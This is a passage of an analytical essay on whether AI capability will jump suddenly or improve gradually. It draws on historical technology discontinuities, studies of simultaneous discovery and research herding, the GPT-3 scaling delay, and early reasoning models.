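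Karnofsky worried that Bensinger's reasoning would also apply to the many start-ups that say they are about to transform an industry, since their claims also depend on physical facts that outsiders don't know. If ignorance of the facts were enough to justify a chance above 5 per cent, Karnofsky would have to give the same chance to all these claims, most of which fail. He noted that Thiel, who believes in secrets, had invested in several companies with grand plans for physical technology. Thiel has been extremely successful as an investor overall, but as far as Karnofsky knew, none of those companies had come close to achieving their plans.

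### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts (2019) is the most systematic attempt to find out how rare these jumps are. The group collected about ninety suggestions from the public, personal contacts and searches for graphs with abrupt changes. It had no formal procedure for choosing among them and favoured cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas.

AI Impacts reports 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress, 39 of which were larger than a hundred years. Many came from short or noisy records in which a new point could easily fall far from the trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that only ten events clearly broke with a well-established trend by more than a century.

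| Event | What rose | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
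| *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| New ceramic superconductor | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |

About 32 per cent of the trends contained at least one of these clear jumps of more than a century. But the trends often cover long periods, so on average there was only about one per thousand years of records. Grace also calculated that these jumps made up 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend. A milestone at a random point along a trend would therefore have about a 14 per cent chance of falling inside one. That is well above Shah's 5 per cent, but it is probably too high for technology in general because the group favoured suspicious cases.

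Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change of slope, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace thought a jump might be a sign of more fast progress to come, but she had not checked this carefully.

Grace lists whether more effort makes jumps less likely among the questions she had yet to answer, so the study doesn't directly test the smoothing argument. The cases are mixed. The Paris Gun, a German weapon from the First World War, set its altitude record when hardly anybody was trying to set one. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic had many competitors, because a newspaper had offered a large prize, yet the jump still equaled 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

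That jump happened because aeroplanes could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they had enough range. If the Wright Flyer could have made the crossing at its top speed of about 30 miles per hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Aeroplanes then became much faster while their range slowly increased, so the Atlantic record showed all of that gain in speed at once in 1919. Anyone following both speed and range could have seen the jump coming. It therefore did not come from a secret, and more competitors would not necessarily have prevented it.

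The superconductors fit the argument from secrets better. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that reached about that limit, and another exceeded 90 kelvin the next year. The field had apparently overlooked a promising class of materials for years because it trusted the theory. But the first ceramic was only 26 years ahead of the trend, and the larger jump came after other researchers knew where to look. This supports the smoothing argument's claims that first versions are weak and quickly copied, but it also shows how fast progress can be after the first clue.

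The history of the transatlantic telegraph cable suggests that a single person can affect when a discovery arrives. Cyrus West Field led all five attempts to lay the cable, supplied much of the money and kept raising more after the early failures. Grace suspected that his perseverance brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years, though it would have made little difference to the size of the jump in speed.

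A commenter on the 2021 transcript made a broader survey of 50 technologies and judged that 24 per cent had a big jump at some point in their history. Shah, replying in the comments, thought that this was reasonable but that the chance of a jump near human-level AI must be lower, because it would have to happen at one particular point. As an illustration, suppose a technology's history has five equal stretches and a jump is equally likely in each:

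Chance of no jump in the whole history: 100 − 24 = 76 per cent

Chance of a jump in one particular stretch: 1 − 0.76^(1/5) ≈ 5 per cent

Shah lowered his estimate further because people had worked on AI for 60 years and had probably found the easier secrets. He also knew of nothing that should cause a jump, and thought people could have foreseen nuclear weapons and spaceflight.

He disputed several of the commenter's cases, arguing that they had involved little research effort. Before the printing press, Europeans produced about 50,000 manuscripts a year with about 25,000 person-years of labour, but they presumably put much less work into improving the process. A large industry can therefore contain a very small research field. Similarly, AI companies' spending on chips and customers does not necessarily increase the search for new paradigms.

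### Why bridge lengths may say little about minds

Bensinger did not think that a longer list of technologies would help much. He thought that once we know a technology is meant to think like a person, we should study people and AI, and spend little time on telescopes and steam engines. He said that someone who walks into a bookshop should not worry that most shops don't sell books, since once we know what kind of shop we are in, we learn almost nothing about it from the average shop.

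Bensinger's main reason for treating AI as special is human intelligence. Humans can do biochemistry and particle physics, although neither existed where they evolved, and they have already used their intelligence to take over the world once. The first AI with this ability might be poor compared with later versions and still be far more capable than every AI before it. He could think of no physical mechanism that would make new inventions weak just because they were new.

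Ngo agreed that the physics of bridges has little in common with how minds work. But he thought the history of technology is also evidence about the people who make it. If great leaps of insight are rare, AGI is more likely to come from a path that doesn't need one. History may also show that people usually exaggerate the difference between old and new technology.

Bensinger replied that neither lesson would have helped anyone in 1800 estimate the power of a nuclear bomb. Even if there had been both an easy and a hard path to the bomb, its power would have depended on nuclear physics. Shah accepted this and thought the remaining question was whether AGI involves anything comparable to entirely new physics. He guessed that it does not, especially if it arrives soon.

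Their exchange narrowed the disagreement. Historical rates are useful if AGI is a larger version of today's AI, but much less so if it depends on an unknown principle. Ngo's point about insight is relevant in both cases because it concerns how often people find such principles, regardless of what the principles can do. It is a modest reason to expect gradual progress, but we can't use it to estimate how large the jump would be if progress weren't gradual.

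The commenter davidad described the same disagreement mathematically. In a simple version, progress after time t is the sum of three parts:

X(t) = bt + σB(t) + J(t)

Here b is the steady rate of progress, B(t) is continuous random variation, σ sets the size of that variation, and J(t) is the sum of all sudden jumps so far. Continuous variation looks much the same in every field, so researchers can estimate it from past data. Rare jumps are harder to estimate because they differ greatly from one another and a short record may contain none. Someone who thinks jumps are negligible will therefore learn a lot from bridges, solar panels and batteries, while someone who thinks jumps matter most will learn little even from a thousand years without one. davidad suspected that Yudkowsky treats neither the variation nor the jumps as negligible, which would explain why Yudkowsky expects most years to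 be uneventful but still rejects the trend as a guide to AGI.

### Simultaneous discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently. This counts against the idea that deep insights depend on rare minds, because we would then expect most of them to have a single discoverer. Some discoveries appear to have only one because other researchers abandoned their work when a rival published first. The law professor Mark Lemley made a similar argument about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), claiming that two or more teams made nearly every major invention at about the same time. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876.

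Cases like these support the smoothing argument. They suggest that many ideas become reachable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, so no single person is indispensable, and that a discoverer's rivals are usually close behind. But they don't show that the discoveries are small steps. If three teams found the same powerful method in the same month, the state of the art would still jump.

Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages over a monitored line, is a complicated case. Commenters on the 2021 debate counted three discoveries of it, by the British intelligence agency GCHQ, Ralph Merkle, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. GCHQ kept its version secret, and few people understood or liked Merkle's. Diffie had not read Merkle's work and thought the goal impossible, but he kept working on the problem because he knew that somebody named Merkle was convinced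 it could be solved. Several people found the idea, but two of the three discoveries did little to give the wider world an early, weak version of it.

Lists of simultaneous discoveries also undercount the ideas that matter most to the critics. A discovery that nobody duplicated can't appear on such a list, and one that nobody has made yet can't appear in any history at all. Suppose, as an illustration, that a field contains 100 ordinary ideas and ten deep ones. Over a decade, an ordinary idea has three independent discoverers on average and a deep one has 0.2. If discoveries happen at random, the expected results are:

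| | Ordinary ideas | Deep ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Existing ideas | 100 | 10 |
| Found by at least one person | 95 | 1.8 |
| Found by two or more people | 80 | 0.2 |
| Found by nobody | 5 | 8.2 |

In this field, 83 per cent of discoveries would have more than one discoverer, even though more than eight of the ten deep ideas would still be undiscovered. A historian who looked only at the discoveries might conclude that none depended on rare insight. If the field doubled in size, the expected number of deep discoveries would rise from 1.8 to 3.3 if the newcomers were as capable as everyone else, but would stay at 1.8 if they could find only ordinary ideas. The history of simultaneous discovery could look almost the same in both cases, so we can't use it to work out how much a larger field helps with the deepest ideas.

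The timing of old discoveries raises a similar difficulty, because nobody can settle how late a discovery came without knowing how many people were looking for it. In 1982, Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for drawing conclusions from many uncertain facts at once. Supporters of the view that insights arrive late ask why nobody published it in 1962. One answer is that people had little reason to develop such a method before they had computers to run it on. But a computer of the 1960s could probably have run belief propagation. People also sometimes develop such methods before computers exist. Carl Friedrich Gauss had the basic idea of the fast Fourier transform, a method for breaking a signal into its frequencies, in 1805, and the modern version appeared in 1965.

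### Byrnes and the brain-like paradigm

Steven Byrnes, who researches the brain for clues about future AI, applied the idea of a hidden insight to today's crowded field in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He begins with the old "foom" scenario, in which a small team's system improves itself from unimpressive to far more capable than humans within days, weeks or perhaps months. The system needs very little compute, hence the essay's subtitle, "Brain in a box in a basement".

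Byrnes thinks something like this could still happen through a paradigm other than large language models. He expects a powerful new paradigm because of how the human brain evolved. Humans are much better than chimpanzees at rocketry, biology, quantum mechanics and writing grant applications, but evolution had too little time after the two lines separated to add a complicated new mechanism for each. He therefore expects a fairly simple set of learning methods to account for many abilities. Someone who worked out those methods would not have to develop each ability separately.

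This is also why he expects that it will take very little research to get from a system that seems irrelevant to a superintelligent one. An incomplete version of the methods may barely work even on toy problems, so people outside a small research community would have no reason to notice it. By the time the methods produce something impressive, the researchers will have already done most of the difficult work. Outsiders might then have two years before a system surpassed humans at everything. Even if they had 10 or 25 years, they could still be unaware of the approach during the early work.

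The argument about evolution is better evidence that the methods are compact than that they would improve quickly. A compact method can still take decades to find and years to get right. And if larger brains explain much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, as Christiano thought, other primates' brains would already contain most of the necessary methods.

Byrnes anticipated the objection, which he associated with Christiano, that somebody would already have found a much more powerful paradigm if one existed. He conceded that when an invention could make a lot of money, it is rather rare for a breakthrough that brings large new abilities to come years after it first became possible. But he thought there were at least a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and the 2025 "torpedo" baseball bat, which moved more of the wood to where players usually hit the ball.

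These examples show that profitable ideas can remain unused for a long time. They are weaker evidence about AI, because neither invention had thousands of well-paid researchers looking for it, and neither had an effect comparable to what Byrnes expects from AI. An idea may escape notice more easily when each person who might find it has little to gain.

A critic replying under *Foom & Doom 1* argued that Christiano's reasons for expecting a gradual takeoff apply equally to paradigms other than language models, and that Byrnes's reasons for expecting so little remaining research were not compelling. A brain-like system would also have worse versions that investors could notice. Byrnes's argument requires the stage between "barely works" and "better than humans" to be too short for investors to react.

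With past technologies, this stage seems to have usually lasted long enough to notice. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, found that the first version of a major technology is almost always terrible. The first laser's spot was too dim to photograph well enough for publication, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after three weeks. Inventors first concentrate on getting a device to work at all, then learn from its faults how to make a useful one. Korzekwa also found that performance usually improves very quickly after the first version. He had not tested these patterns rigorously and thought there was about an even chance that at least one pattern in his essay was mostly wrong.

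Korzekwa's clearest exception is nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret and with scarce materials, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested the basic device. Korzekwa concluded that a multi-billion-dollar government effort might similarly make the first version of an important AI method powerful enough to threaten the world. Heavy funding can therefore make progress less gradual if a project spends the money finishing a system before showing anyone an early version.

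Another difference is whether theory comes before the technology. A commenter in 2021 noted that Thomas Savery built the first commercial steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of how efficient such an engine could be. Early engines were very poor because their makers had to improve them by trial and error. The Manhattan Project's scientists, by contrast, could calculate the greatest possible energy of their bomb before they built it. If researchers understood the brain's learning methods well enough to make such calculations, the first good brain-like AI could be close to the best possible one.

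Deep learning has developed more like the steam engine. Someone replying to an earlier version of the case for a brain-like paradigm pointed out that deep learning advanced through many small improvements, such as better starting values and training procedures for networks, a process researchers jokingly call "graduate student descent". A brain-like paradigm might follow the same course once it began to work, because thousands of researchers could help find its remaining faults. But this would require its discoverers to publish their early results.

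## Which field has to be large: neglected approaches, herding and secrecy

The field of AI is enormous, but very few of its researchers are trying to build a brain-like AI. The first premise of the smoothing argument is that valuable goals attract many researchers and much money, but it doesn't specify whether to count everyone in AI or only the people who share an approach.

The reader who objected to Christiano's confidence in 2021 thought this made the argument too easy to defend. Start-ups sometimes succeed where large companies have failed, even though the large companies would also have profited from succeeding. A defender can say that the field was uncrowded because the start-up was the only firm working on its particular problem, but then needs a reason to count that problem as the field rather than the whole software industry. Similarly, few people were building heavier-than-air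 machines when the Wright brothers began, but the field of flight was fairly crowded if we include balloons and airships.

Yudkowsky complained about this kind of defence in the case of Go, and the reader applied the same point to AGI. If a small group built AGI with an unfamiliar method, which the reader called Technology X, a defender could say that AI was crowded but Technology X was not. The reader didn't think it would help to answer that AGI will have to be good at science and that many people already apply AI to science, because this doesn't explain why "AI for science" is the right field. Defenders may believe that existing methods will lead to AGI, in which case their confidence comes from that belief and has little to do with the size of the field.

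### Choosing the field in advance

In his reply, Christiano defined the field by its goal. If a goal is obviously valuable, many people will pursue it, using every approach they find promising. He would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the state of the art on a task that people care a lot about, even one as broad as making money. He agreed that this sometimes happens, but thought it accounts for a small share of progress. People could also tell the story of Technology X about fusion reactors, solar panels, rockets or semiconductors. If the story were often true, such upsets should be common in those industries' histories.

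This makes the argument testable, as long as we choose the goal before we know the result. A researcher could pick a task, add up what everybody spends on it, and count how often an approach with less than 1 per cent of the money beats the record by several years' worth of progress. Under this rule, Christiano's explanation of the jump in Go is fair, because few people were paid to write better Go programs. Nobody could explain a sudden jump to AGI in the same way, because companies spend enormous sums on that goal.

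The nearest available figures are rough, and neither shows how many jumps came from neglected approaches. AI Impacts found that clear jumps made up 14 per cent of progress in an average trend, but the group favoured cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. For algorithms that solve problems such as scheduling or finding routes through networks, one commenter guessed that big jumps account for about 10 per cent of progress on a logarithmic scale, and less on the problems people care about most.

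Even a good count would give only a rate, and AGI may arrive only once. Another commenter suggested judging start-ups by the returns on all of them, not just the winners. If start-ups as a group earned 100 per cent while the rest of the economy earned 5 per cent, investors would clearly be missing something. A return of 10 per cent would look like ordinary compensation for risk. The reader replied that a smooth average expectation is very different from smooth progress. Some invented numbers show why:

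100 start-ups × $1 million = $100 million invested

99 fail and one returns $110 million, so the overall return is 10 per cent

The investors have earned an unremarkable return overall, but one company has multiplied the money invested in it 110-fold. Funding can therefore be well spread across a field and still produce a result that surprises everyone.

The reader also doubted that the size of a project's budget could limit its effects. If physicists thought the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might create a black hole, its small cost compared with world output would not reassure them. Christiano answered that he was predicting fairly continuous growth in AI's performance, not that AI was safe.

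### A thousand groups that search like twenty

Even after we have chosen the field, counting its researchers can mislead us. They read the same papers, apply to the same funders and learn from the same teachers, so they tend to make the same wrong choices.

Statisticians describe this with an effective number of independent groups. Suppose that n groups make equally variable choices, and that every pair of groups has the same correlation, ρ. The correlation is zero if the groups choose independently and one if they always choose alike. The variance of their average choice is then:

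(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here σ² is the variance of a single group's choice. Independent groups would have a variance of σ² divided by their number, so we can work out how many independent groups would vary as much as the correlated ones:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As an illustration, take 1,000 groups with a correlation of 0.05:

1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.05) = 1,000 ÷ 50.95 ≈ 20

| Correlation | 100 groups | 1,000 groups | 10,000 groups |
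|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The effective number of independent groups can't exceed one divided by the correlation between groups, however many join. At a correlation of 0.05, growing from 100 groups to 10,000 adds the equivalent of about three independent groups.

The formula describes averages, whereas a neglected approach needs only one group to try it. Suppose there is a five-in-six chance that the field's shared beliefs rule out some approach, in which case nobody tries it. Otherwise, each group has a 6 per cent chance of trying it. Each group's overall chance is then 1 per cent, and the correlation between any two groups' choices is again about 0.05.

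Independent choices: 1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 99.996 per cent chance that somebody tries it

Shared beliefs: 1/6 × (1 − 0.94^1,000) ≈ 17 per cent chance that somebody tries it

With only 100 groups, the second figure would still be about 17 per cent, so the other 900 add almost nothing. But adding one group that ignores the shared beliefs and has a 10 per cent chance of trying the approach raises that figure to 25 per cent.

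Nobody knows how correlated researchers' choices are, and the correlation probably depends on the decision. Thousands of researchers may choose fairly independently when they adjust details of a language model, but much less independently when they decide whether to work on language models at all. A field could therefore be large enough to make steady progress within a paradigm but effectively small in the search for the next one.

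### Why researchers crowd together

Researchers can have good reasons to follow one another. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) reviews economic models that show how individually sensible choices can leave a field too narrow. In Daron Acemoglu's model, researchers do better by improving the dominant technology than by working on a second-best alternative, because none of them captures the full benefit of having an alternative. In another model, competitors put too much effort into areas that look profitable and too little into the rest. In a third, firms race towards the discoveries that pay soonest, even when other research would lead to more valuable ones later.

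Equipment also favours the dominant approach, which adds to the advantage of its existing results. After AlexNet, for example, companies designed chips and software for neural networks. Sara Hooker, whose work Klinger and his co-authors cite, calls this a "hardware lottery" because an idea's success depends partly on whether suitable machines happen to exist.

To measure how varied AI research is, Klinger and colleagues collected 1.84 million papers posted to an online archive up to August 2020 and picked out those about AI. An algorithm grouped words that often appear together into topics. The team then measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how different the topics were from one another.

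On two of their three measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The third measure, which ignores how many papers each topic has, rose and levelled off earlier. But 60 per cent of all the field's papers appeared after 2018, so the total number of papers grew about two and a half times in less than two years without the field becoming clearly more diverse.

In random samples of 1,000 papers, research involving companies covered a narrower range than other research on every measure. The difference is less certain when Klinger and his co-authors compare 188 organisations and allow for how much each publishes. Only five of their 18 estimates are more than about two standard errors from zero, so chance could explain most of the others. Some leading universities, including Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also appeared among the narrowest organisations,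 though with wide margins of error. Papers involving companies received about 26 citations on average, compared with about 14 for other papers, so companies may influence research outside their own laboratories.

These results support the idea of herding only indirectly, because the team measured the diversity of topics rather than approaches. A paper that uses deep learning to read medical scans adds a topic but not a new approach, so some of the diversity that appeared after 2012 may just reflect deep learning spreading to new uses. On the other hand, the team measured diversity in relative terms, so a field can look no more diverse while many more people explore unusual ideas. If 1 per cent of researchers work on unusual approaches, a field of 1,000 has ten of them and a field of 10,000 has a hundred. The data also end in 2020, before so much of the field moved to language models.

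### What happens to new ideas in large fields

Even if somebody tries a neglected approach, other researchers have to notice it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this becomes harder as a field grows. Busy readers judge new work by how it relates to famous papers, so ideas that don't fit are less likely to be published, read or cited. New ideas also compete with one another, which Chu and Evans compare to grains of sand falling on a pile. If the grains fall slowly, one grain can eventually cause an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, many small avalanches interfere with one another.

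They tested this on about 90 million papers in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014. AI was one of the ten largest subjects. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the subject produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it produced 100,000. Across all subjects, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next rose from 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 at 100,000.

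Chu and Evans also used a measure of disruption from an earlier paper by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and Evans. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on.

| Papers published in the field each year | Share that are disruptive | Share that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

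The falling percentages look bad for the smoothing argument, but the number of highly disruptive papers still rises:

1,000 × 8.8% = 88 highly disruptive papers a year

100,000 × 0.6% = 600 highly disruptive papers a year

A field a hundred times larger therefore produces more of these papers, but only about seven times as many. The larger field will make more use of them only if people have time to read them.

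Chu and Evans also looked at how long successful papers took to join the most-cited 0.1 per cent of their field. For papers published in 1980, they estimate a median of nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in one with 100,000. In large fields, new work seems either to become famous almost at once or to remain obscure, which is hard to reconcile with the gradual growth in support described in the third premise.

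Citations measure attention, though, and machines can improve steadily while people keep citing the same old papers. A 1976 article has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, but Chu and Evans acknowledge that the field has still advanced. Progress may also happen in specialities smaller than the fields Chu and Evans studied.

A field's age is another possible explanation, because fields usually grow as they get older. Chu and Evans suggest in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that a young field may try many directions, settle on a fruitful set of ideas and then grow because of them. They found that size was associated with these patterns even after they allowed for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes.

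A blog post about the study, also titled *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), points out an exception for breakthroughs that a single researcher or small laboratory can easily check. These may still spread quickly, because each laboratory gains by adopting them. The post gives deep learning and the gene-editing tool CRISPR as examples. If this is right, a large field would quickly adopt a new AI method that works on one computer, but might ignore one whose value becomes clear only after somebody has spent millions of dollars on it.

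Team size may matter too. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) argue that large teams develop science and technology while small teams disrupt them. If so, extra money would do more to uncover new paradigms if it funded more small teams than if it enlarged existing ones. But it's hard to tell from this kind of evidence whether small teams cause disruption or whether people with unusual ideas have trouble recruiting large teams.

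### How rich laboratories passed over scaling

Well-funded rivals can neglect an approach that several of them could easily afford, as happened with GPT-3. OpenAI announced the model in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the next largest model of its kind, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, and 117 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-2. It had learned only to predict the next piece of text, but it could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples.

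In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen asked why OpenAI's richer rivals hadn't built GPT-3 first. Money can't have been the main obstacle. Branwen estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, and it used only about twice as much compute as OpenAI's estimate for DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Google had invented the transformer, on which GPT-3 was based. Branwen wrote that both DeepMind and Google's AI laboratory, Google Brain, had the hardware, budgets and people.

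In Branwen's view, Google Brain and DeepMind lacked the belief that simple networks would become far more capable if they were made much larger. He thought Google Brain was too focused on practical, short-term work. DeepMind also expected to need large models, but thought it first had to find the right algorithms for each part of intelligence, one at a time, using the brain as a guide. OpenAI was betting on what Branwen called a secret, in Thiel's sense. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever later said that the ideas already existed, and that the missing ingredient, besides data and compute, was conviction.

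Other laboratories could read about this secret. In 2017 the Chinese company Baidu published an early study of how performance improves with scale, and OpenAI published its own curves before it announced GPT-3. An idea can therefore be public and still give an advantage to the few people who believe it, and counting researchers or publications would not reveal that advantage.

Branwen judged his subjects' beliefs from outside, partly from researchers' tweets, so his account of their motives is less reliable than his comparison of their resources. A company might also have had good commercial reasons to leave an expensive experiment to others. Whatever the reasons, there was a real delay. In late October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3 was announced, Branwen could find no other model close to its size, and none even larger than Turing-NLG.

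Whether GPT-3 was a jump depends on what we measure. Its error in predicting text was on roughly the same curve as that of smaller models, as OpenAI had forecast, though Branwen had expected the curve to start bending by then. Standard language tests gave little sign of how flexible the model would be, so people who relied on them had less warning than people who tried it out. The neglect of scaling therefore left much of the field surprised by GPT-3, even though there was no clear break in the trend OpenAI was following.

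The rivals caught up fairly soon. By May 2022, Branwen reported that several organisations had built their own models like GPT-3, that Facebook was releasing one to the public, and that DeepMind and Google Brain had made scaling a priority. In 2020 he had asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race towards models a hundred times larger that could also handle images and video. The answer in a note added to the essay in October 2025 is "Roughly, yes."

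This counts against the first premise and for the fourth. A valuable goal had attracted money and talent, but most of it went to other approaches until one laboratory showed what the neglected one could do. Rivals then needed about two years to follow. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the most valuable secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Wiener argued that once scientists know a problem has an answer, they are about halfway to finding it. A two-year lead was too short for OpenAI to leave everyone else behind, but it might matter much more with a technology that improves faster.

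### Who pays for an alternative

One participant in a discussion of Branwen's essay suggested that people try a big, speculative idea when their resources and enthusiasm together are great enough. Compute had to become very cheap before AlexNet because nobody believed in neural networks strongly enough to spend much on them. If this is right, a richer field will try more unlikely ideas, since people need only mild curiosity to run a test they can easily afford. Another participant thought companies would have reached large models anyway, by making each one a bit bigger than the last to beat their competitors. On this view, OpenAI's belief in scaling gained it a few years at most.

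Competition also gives some laboratories a reason to try different approaches. Branwen argued that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind by copying its approach, because DeepMind had more people and secure funding from Google. OpenAI therefore had little to lose by betting on scaling, since it would have remained behind otherwise. A newcomer that can't afford to train the largest language models today faces a similar choice, and may do better by trying something else.

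But abundant money can also draw people away from unusual work. Branwen suspected that this had happened in China, where surveillance and online shopping paid so well that researchers neglected other parts of AI. The same could happen with language models. The more they earn, the more income and access to chips a researcher gives up by leaving them to work on an alternative. An alternative could then get more funding every year and still fall further behind language models in people and equipment.

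Governments could pay for alternatives, but Klinger and his co-authors see three obstacles. Officials prefer technologies that promise quick economic benefits. They also find it hard to judge work outside the mainstream, because the researchers doing it know far more about its quality and may exaggerate it to win grants. Finally, public research budgets are small compared with those of the large technology companies.

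Whether funding for alternatives broadens the search depends on what the money pays for. A new laboratory may promise another paradigm and then spend most of its budget on chips to train a fairly ordinary neural network. Several laboratories may also choose the same alternative. They would add competition once that approach worked, but until then they would broaden the search little more than one laboratory would.

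### AI agents as extra researchers

With AI agents that can run experiments, a field could multiply its number of researchers without hiring anyone. But copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to judge ideas in similar ways. If their choices had a correlation of 0.2, 10,000 of them would search like five independent groups. Agents from different companies might add a little more variety, though companies train their models on much of the same text.

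Agents could still speed up research a great deal where progress comes from simple tests, as Greenblatt suggested it often does with training data. They would therefore help most with the small steps in the second premise. They might help less with ideas that everybody has dismissed, especially if their training text is full of reasons to dismiss those ideas.

A laboratory could get around this by assigning approaches to its AI agents. Human researchers avoid unpopular approaches partly to protect their careers, but agents have no careers, so a company could tell some of them to spend a year on ideas its staff consider hopeless. In the illustration with shared beliefs, one group that ignored those beliefs did far more than 900 that followed them. Likewise, a few hundred agents assigned to different approaches could achieve more than thousands that choose for themselves.

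Agents make the labour cheaper, but somebody would still have to pay for experiments such as training a large model, and agents use chips too. The obstacle to GPT-3 was a reluctance to spend money on a known idea, and more researchers suggesting the same idea might not have changed that. People would also have to recognise a good result. If agents produce ten times as many papers, the overload that Chu and Evans describe could get worse, unless other agents can pick out the few worth reading.

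### When private progress looks like a jump

Some apparent jumps happen only because outsiders missed the earlier results. Christiano said in 2021 that when a new approach seemed to appear suddenly, it usually came from a big private project that had been kept quiet for a while. Its staff might do 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, and they would see their results improve along the way while everyone else saw a sudden advance. He thought such cases were becoming less common fairly quickly.

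The size of such a jump depends on how long the secrecy lasts. Suppose the published record stands at 50 points and gains four points a year, while a company has an unpublished method that starts at 44 points and gains 12 points a year. Both reach 53 points after nine months.

| Time of announcement | Published record | Company's method | Jump that outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 53 | 53 | None |
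| 18 months | 56 | 62 | 1.5 years of progress |
| 3 years | 62 | 80 | 4.5 years of progress |

After the crossover point, each year of secrecy adds two years to the jump, because the new method's lead over the old one grows by eight points a year, while the old one improves by only four. The company's own researchers see no jump.

The amount of hidden work can also grow even if companies wait no longer than before to publish. A team of 20 takes a year to do 20 person-years of work, while a company with 1,000 researchers takes about a week. If that company waits six months before publishing, it has hidden 500 person-years of work. Christiano's point that new projects are becoming small relative to the whole field is less reassuring if one company employs a large part of that field.

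Outsiders can't always tell neglect from secrecy. After GPT-3 appeared, one reader of Branwen's essay asked why Google couldn't have already trained an even larger model and kept quiet about it. Branwen replied that, as far as he could tell, the company didn't believe in scaling enough to do so. The public record fit both explanations, but Google would have had to catch up if it had neglected scaling, and might have been ahead of everyone if it had kept a model secret.

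Klinger and his co-authors give several reasons why technology companies published so much of their AI research. Publishing helped the companies recruit, and a rival couldn't easily use a method without the original company's data and computers. The large companies also earned money in different markets, so they had less to lose by helping one another. That last reason weakens once they all sell the same kind of AI to the same customers.

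## Reasoning models as a test, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024 and kept most of the details to itself. Reasoning models are the closest recent case of a new paradigm in a large field. Developers train them in a new way, and they benefit from time to think, which earlier models could hardly use, though one could still call them an improvement within the old paradigm because they are language models. The field was also as rich and competitive as the smoothing argument requires, since by 2024 the large AI companies were selling the same kind of AI to the same customers. Reasoning models are therefore a fair test of the argument, especially of its fourth premise, that rivals copy quickly.

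### What o1 changed

An ordinary language model learns to predict text and starts answering a hard question as quickly as an easy one. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its model o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning first, trying an approach, checking its steps and starting again when it gets stuck. OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each problem. On the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems at the first attempt and o1 solved 74 per cent. Outsiders had some warning, because researchers had been publishing weaker ways of training models on their own successful reasoning since 2022, but nothing public showed how large the gain would be.

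### The size of the jump

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, because models tend to reach the top of any one benchmark within one to three years. The scale gives 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model, and the smaller o1-mini. In Epoch AI's latest scores, o1-preview has 135.8 points and o1-mini has 136.6. The full o1 followed on 17 December with 142.7. By then, the record had risen by 12.7 points in six months.

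To turn this into years of progress, we need the earlier rate. Epoch AI fitted a line to the record-setting models from December 2021 onward and found a rate of about 8.3 points a year before the trend sped up:

12.7 ÷ 8.3 ≈ 1.5 years of progress at the earlier rate

1.5 − 0.5 years that actually passed = a jump of 1 year

Other baselines give larger jumps.

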